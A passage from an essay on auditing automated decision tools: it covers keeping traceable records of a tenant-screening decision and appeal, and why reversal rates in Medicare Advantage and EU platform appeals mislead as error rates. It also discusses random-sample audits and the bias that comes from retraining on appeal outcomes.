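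The affected person shouldn't see the internal labels. "Accepted" on the tenant's file, for example, means that she lost. She needs to know what the landlord decided, when it takes effect, whether it is on hold, when his answer is due, and which of her documents he has received. Colorado's August proposal bans "incomprehensible internal codes" from the data a deployer sends the affected person.

The same proposal could mislead a tenant about which version assessed her. If the landlord meets the proposal's disclosure duty with one general web page, a tenant whom version 4.1 advised against in February will read in March that the landlord uses version 4.2. He could avoid this by printing the version on her letter or listing the dates when he used each version.

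People who have already acted on the old advice are the hardest to reach because they have no reason to look again. In the lease case, they might include the agent showing the flat to other families and any landlord who bought the same screening report. Marking a record as withdrawn does very little for such people, judging by how scientists treat retracted papers. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction and found that only 5.4 per cent acknowledged the retraction.

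Sending people a message makes them more likely to know about a change. *Impact of an Automated Email Notification System for Results of Tests Pending at Discharge* (Dalal and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial of emails about test results that came back after a patient had gone home. Among the hospital doctors responsible for these patients, 76 per cent knew about the results if the system emailed them, compared with 38 per cent without an email. For the patients' primary care doctors, the figures were 57 and 33 per cent. Since about a quarter of the hospital doctors still didn't know after being emailed, a message about a change that could lead to someone losing her home should ask for a reply, and somebody should telephone if none comes.

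To tell recipients that a recommendation has been revised, the deployer must have logged who received it. Similarly, under US credit-reporting law, once a reporting agency deletes a false item, the person can have the agency notify anyone she names who received her report in the past six months, or two years if it was for employment. A tenant with a false violation in a screening report should use this right, because the landlord can't tell who else bought the report.

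Showing people a longer history has mixed effects. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain judged images and videos in a social media feed. Seeing where an item came from and how it had been edited often made participants doubt deceptive items, as intended. But when that information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest items, because they confused the reliability of the history with the truth of the content. Tenancy files are very different from social media, but a reviewer could make the opposite mistake and take an unbroken log as evidence that the violations happened.

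### The lease case as a log

Suppose the landlord refuses to renew on 1 February 2027, as before, but this time answers promptly. F1 and F2 are copies of the tenant's file, R1 and R2 are recommendations, and D1 and D2 are decisions.

| | Date | Entry | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 January | Version 4.1 scores F1 (three violations) at 0.60 against a threshold of 0.75 and advises against renewal | R1 issued |
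| 2 | 1 February | The employee follows R1, noting no facts from outside the file. D1 is to refuse renewal from 31 March | R1 accepted |
| 3 | 5 February | The landlord sends the notice by email and post, naming version 4.1. The tenant asks for her data | No change |
| 4 | 19 February | The landlord sends her F1 and the score | No change |
| 5 | 22 February | She asks for a correction and a review and attaches the clearance letter | D1 under appeal |
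| 6 | 23 February | The landlord acknowledges the request, stays D1 until he answers it, and tells the letting agent to stop viewings | D1 under appeal and paused |
| 7 | 1 March | The developer replaces version 4.1 with 4.2 and keeps 4.1 available for reruns | No change |
| 8 | 8 March | The reviewer opens the letter and calls the inquiry office, which confirms that it cleared her of all three violations | No change |
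| 9 | 9 March | The reviewer reverses D1, citing the call and her record of paying on time. D2 is to renew for 12 months | D1 overturned |
| 10 | 9 March | Staff correct the file (F2). Version 4.1 scores it at 0.90 | R1 superseded by R2 |
| 11 | 10 March | The landlord sends the tenant the result and the reasons, and tells the agent and the company that supplied the violations | No change |
| 12 | 11 March | The agent confirms. The supplier has not replied, so a named employee will call on 15 March | No change |

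The reviewer decides in entry 9, before anyone reruns the tool. This sequence satisfies both the August proposal's ban on automated help with a review and its requirement to repeat the process with corrected data.

Entry 10 is still useful after she has won because it shows that the false violations alone caused the refusal, which gives the landlord a reason to check whether other tenants' files also lack clearances.

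### Cost, privacy and monitoring of staff

Business groups object to the cost of such records. Seyfarth, a law firm, warned that the traceability provisions in Colorado's August proposal might require new commitments from vendors and new internal record-keeping. Storage is a minor expense. A lender that refuses 10,000 applications a month and keeps 50 kilobytes on each for three years needs 18 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Staff time costs more. If one refused applicant in 14 appeals and each written justification takes five minutes, reviewers will spend about 60 hours a month writing, in addition to about 714 hours reviewing cases at an hour each. The vendors' costs are harder to estimate, because keeping old versions of a large model available could be expensive.

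SIFMA's request to let existing business records satisfy the rule is reasonable if those records let someone who never worked on a case establish which score the employee saw, what data produced it and which version of the tool was running. A deployer can test this on a closed case picked at random.

An append-only record raises a privacy concern because it keeps the false information the tenant wanted removed. The old file should therefore sit in an archive that staff open only for disputes and audits, while the live file contains the corrected data. The log should hold only a fingerprint of each document, with the documents stored elsewhere. Staff can then delete archived documents, such as the clearance letter, when the retention period ends without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

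Managers could also use the record to monitor reviewers. Colorado's list includes the reviewer's name and the times of each review, which would show who reverses the most decisions and who works slowly. That would create the pressure the same proposal tried to prevent. Employers can limit this by giving managers only totals for each type of case and releasing names only to an auditor or for a complaint about a particular review, though in a small office everyone will know who the reviewer was anyway.

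A complete record can still describe a poor review. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that one open question at Colorado's October hearing was whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Timestamps and names are some evidence of independence, and the final status gives the outcome, but quality is harder to record. Ali's AI reviewers kept making serious errors when a new form gave them more options, and more boxes to fill in may not make people better reviewers either.

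A written justification used to be decent evidence that a reviewer had thought about the case, but a chatbot can now produce a convincing one in seconds. A justification is more useful if it includes something an outsider can check, such as the reviewer's call to the inquiry office on 8 March. A deployer could also have a second reviewer decide a sample of closed appeals from the evidence in the record, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

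## What appeal records show about a tool's errors

A complete log lets a reviewer reconstruct one case. A deployer with thousands of logs can also count how often its decisions are overturned on appeal. In American health insurance, which has the best records for comparing this rate with the tool's error rate, the two can be very different.

Medicare Advantage plans make doctors ask for approval, known as prior authorisation, before many costly treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the plans' reports to CMS and found that the plans refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives similar figures for 2024,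 when the plans refused 4.1 million requests, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the plans reversed 80.7 per cent of those.

In 2023, 11.7 per cent of refusals were appealed and plans overturned 81.7 per cent of those, so appeals reversed about 9.6 per cent of all refusals. Nobody appealed the other 88.3 per cent. If every refusal had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.6 per cent, if the plans had upheld all the additional refusals, to 97.9 per cent, if they had reversed them all. The 82 per cent overturn rate would apply to all refusals only if the unappealed ones were as weak as the appealed ones.

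These figures also mix refusals that software recommended with refusals that staff reached on their own, and insurers don't have to separate them. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Without such a requirement, nobody can calculate an overturn rate for AI tools from these reports.

### Which figures are comparable

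The 2023 and 2024 figures are comparable because they come from the same kind of report, but comparing the 2025 figures with them requires more caution. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace.

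The fall in Medicare Advantage's overturn rate from 81 per cent to 67 is not evidence that the plans improved, because the two figures were calculated differently. The new one covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the counts behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. This gives Kaiser's low overturn rate, 40 per cent in 2025, much more influence than it would have in a full count of appeals, because Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 per cent of refusals in 2024.

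Comparisons between the three programmes are no more reliable. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends an upheld refusal to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has suggested that this makes plans review their own refusals more carefully first. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments.

The figures the inspector general published in June 2026 are more comparable because they cover the same 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term care after a hospital stay, and its *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and rehabilitation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization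 Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) lists the rates side by side. The last two columns below come from multiplying those rates.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals reversed | All refusals reversed on appeal | All requests refused, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| Rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 7% |
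| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 8% |

Skilled nursing had by far the highest overturn rate of these services, but the order reverses when they are ranked by the share of all requests that insurers refused and then had to grant. Patients requesting a long-term hospital bed were about four times as likely to be refused and then win an appeal as those requesting a nursing facility. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that these shares are minimums and that the investigators could not tell from the data how many refusals were inappropriate.

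Patients who won their appeals still had their care delayed. The refusals held up care by five to six days on average, and patients usually spent that time in hospital. Of those who appealed a skilled nursing refusal, 17 per cent waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center, a patients' organisation.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Most people who are refused never appeal, either because they don't know how or because they expect no answer. Those who do may have unusually strong cases. In 2022 figures that KFF published for government-run Medicare, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals for medical equipment, and 64 per cent of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 20 per cent of refusals for regular ambulance transport, and 26 per cent of those appeals succeeded. This difference is consistent with only the strongest cases going forward when appeals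 are rare, but equipment and ambulances could differ for other reasons.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. If the doctor left out a test result and sent it with the appeal, the refusal may have been correct on the file the insurer had. New evidence doesn't explain every reversal, though. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) found that insurers had refused requests for lack of documents when the records already in the file were sufficient.

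Insurers may also reverse refusals out of self-interest. KFF points out that a plan's public star rating suffers if an independent reviewer disagrees with it, so the plan may do better to reverse the few refusals that people appeal than to defend them. Conversely, a refusal can be wrong even if it is upheld, particularly if the reviewer applies the same mistaken rule as the tool.

The inspector general's 2022 report shows what a random sample adds. Its reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They estimated that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approvals. Plans had reversed about 75 per cent of appealed refusals in 2014–2016, nearly six times that rate. Yet in 2018 reversals on appeal amounted to only 86,193 of 1.5 million refusals, or under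 6 per cent. So the overturn rate was much too high as an estimate of error, and the count of reversals was probably too low. (The years differ, and 250 files leave a margin of roughly four points either way.)

Unappealed decisions can be mostly wrong. When Michigan's staff re-examined the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and nobody had appealed, they reversed 85 per cent. Both ends of the range from 10 to 98 per cent are possible in practice.

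### Refuting a claimed accuracy

Appeal records are still good for catching a deployer whose tool is worse than promised. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work this out for social media. All three work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical.

Let D be the number of posts that a platform's software removed in some period, R the number of those that it restored after an appeal, and F the number that it was wrong to remove under its own rules. Each genuine reversal identifies one wrong removal. If ε is the share of reversals that were not genuine, then

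F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

Now suppose the platform promised in advance that no more than a share b of its removals would be wrong. It broke the promise if

(1 − ε)R / D > b.

In their example, a platform removes a million posts, restores 47,000 on appeal and has promised an error rate of at most 3 per cent. The restored posts alone are 4.7 per cent of removals. The platform could have kept its promise only if more than 36 per cent of the reversals did not correct real errors.

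It doesn't matter who appealed. If only lawyers or people with strong cases appeal, R is smaller, but each genuine reversal still counts. The platform also doesn't need to wait for the appeal window to close. In the example, the reversals pass the promised maximum of 30,000 once 64 per cent of them have arrived.

The term ε covers errors in the second review. A reversal isn't genuine if the reviewer restored a post that broke the rules, acted out of goodwill, relied on new evidence or applied a newer policy. Wrongly upheld removals only lower R, so they can hide a broken promise but can't cause a false alarm. To measure ε, Agarwal and colleagues suggest having someone re-examine a sample of successful appeals against the original standard, without knowing the outcomes.

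In health insurance, the conclusion can depend heavily on ε. Suppose the Medicare Advantage plans had promised in 2023 that no more than 5 per cent of refusals would be wrong. They reversed 9.6 per cent of refusals, so the promise fails unless at least 48 per cent of those reversals were not genuine. That is plausible because so many appeals bring new documents, and insurers don't have to publish their reasons for reversing a refusal. The yearly totals may also not match exactly, since the method requires every reversal in R to belong to a decision in D, and a plan could reverse a December refusal in January.

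A small R shows almost nothing about the error rate. A platform that restores 10,000 of a million removed posts may have removed 1 per cent wrongly, or 40 per cent if most of the affected users gave up. It can also lower R by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any posts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want such results reported as "no contradiction detected", and as uninformative where too few decisions were open to appeal for the check to fail.

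Comparing reversals with the platform's own sampling audit doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 3 per cent of removals are wrong and the audit puts the rate at no more than 4 per cent. If the software deteriorates until 6 per cent are wrong, a sound audit will raise its limit to about 7 per cent, and genuine reversals still can't exceed 6 per cent. An alarm triggered only when reversals exceed the audit's limit therefore won't go off however bad the software gets, unless the audit or the count is faulty.

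### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU has the largest body of appeals against automated systems and their operators. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent.

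Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, in full or in part, in 39.1 per cent of them. The reversal rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

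The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the act offers to a self-graded one. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers are strict or that it receives many weak complaints. YouTube suspended users 1.5 million times for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, which may also have discouraged some people with good cases from complaining.

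Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of closed cases. In the second half, across all the largest platforms, 85.5 per cent of 7,770 decided disputes went against the platform. The two figures cover different platforms, so the rise doesn't show that moderation got worse. The higher figure is also hard to interpret because the bodies often can't see the content they are judging. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content, so a platform may lose for sending nothing even if its decision was right.

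Agarwal and colleagues' check can't be applied under the act, because platforms must publish indicators of their software's accuracy but don't have to commit to a target beforehand. The act also lets them define accuracy as the share of decisions that stand after complaints, in which case rejecting more complaints makes the software look more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target in advance and set it independently of the complaint record. They concede that platforms would be tempted to choose an easy target, and suggest requiring the same figure that managers use internally.

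### Checking a random sample

American unemployment insurance already has a better way to find errors than relying on appeals. The Department of Labor has states draw weekly random samples of both refused and paid claims, which independent investigators audit. Each year, every state examines at least 150 refusals of each of three types, and the investigators contact claimants and employers to verify the facts.

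A deployer of an advisory tool could do the same with its refusals, sampling both appealed and unappealed ones. The person re-examining a case should not see the tool's score, the first decision or whether anyone appealed. They should judge separately whether the decision was right on the file as it stood that day and whether it is right now that someone has checked the facts. If it was wrong on the file, the tool or its user made a mistake. If it was right on the file but wrong once the facts were checked, the process failed to collect something, like the tenant's clearance letter.

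Even a modest sample narrows the range enormously. Take the 2023 refusals again, and suppose that auditors examine 400 unappealed ones and would reverse 40, or 10 per cent. The estimated share of all refusals that deserve reversal is then

0.117 × 0.817 + 0.883 × 0.10 = 0.184.

Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 16 to 21 per cent, compared with 10 to 98 from the appeal records alone. (This assumes that the auditors apply the same standard as the plans' own reviewers. The 40 reversals are invented.)

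An overall figure can hide a tool's worst errors. The inspector general found that insurers refused skilled nursing requests from nursing home residents 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its appealed refusals. A deployer should therefore break its results down by group, by contractor and by version of the tool. The sample should include extra files from small groups, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of a sample of 400 has only 20 files, and each error moves its error rate by five points.

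Suppose a deployer has promised to suspend its tool if the error rate exceeds 10 per cent. The sample contains 300 decisions from an old version, with 12 errors, and 100 from a new one, with 16. The overall rate is 7 per cent, which is within the limit. The new version's rate is 16 per cent, but with only 100 decisions the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 23 per cent. The new version stays in use if the rule suspends a tool only after the deployer has shown that it exceeds the limit. If the deployer must instead show that the tool is below the limit, the new version is suspended until a larger sample shows that it is.

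The second rule is better where a refusal can cost someone a home or a treatment, especially if the old version is still available. It also gives the deployer a reason to pay for larger samples. Under either rule, someone outside the team that runs the tool should set the level before the results arrive. Suspension helps only if whatever replaces the tool makes fewer errors, so the audit should include some cases that staff decided without the tool.

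Sampling decisions for review doesn't improve them by itself. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly chose 5 to 10 per cent of its draft opinions for quality review, but a study by Ames and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that this had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Setting a fixed level at which a tool is suspended at least attaches a consequence to a bad result.

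### Learning from appeals

Appeal results contain corrections only from people who were able to appeal. This is a problem for developers, who will want to retrain their tools on these results because each reversal looks like a correction that requires no extra work.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two districts, 200 of them wrongly in each. In the north, half of the wrongly refused people appeal and win. In the south, where fewer people have the time or the English to write a letter, one in twenty does. The developer marks the reversed cases as mistakes and treats every other refusal as correct, so the training data contain 100 mistakes in the north and 10 in the south, although the tool made equally many in both. A tool that can infer an applicant's district will learn to be more generous to northerners. It will also be trained on 190 wrongful southern refusals labelled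 as correct, and the next round of appeals will skew the data in the same way. Any reversal that the lender granted to avoid an argument adds a further error.

A developer could correct for this by giving more weight to reversals from groups that appeal less often. Counting each northern reversal twice and each southern one twenty times gives 200 in both districts. But the developer would need to know how often wrongly refused people in each group appeal, which only a random sample can show, and no weighting can correct for a group in which nobody appeals. Training on the sample itself is simpler.

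Appeals are much more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. Once one tenant's appeal exposes the missing clearances, the landlord can add them for every tenant, including those who never complained, without retraining anything.
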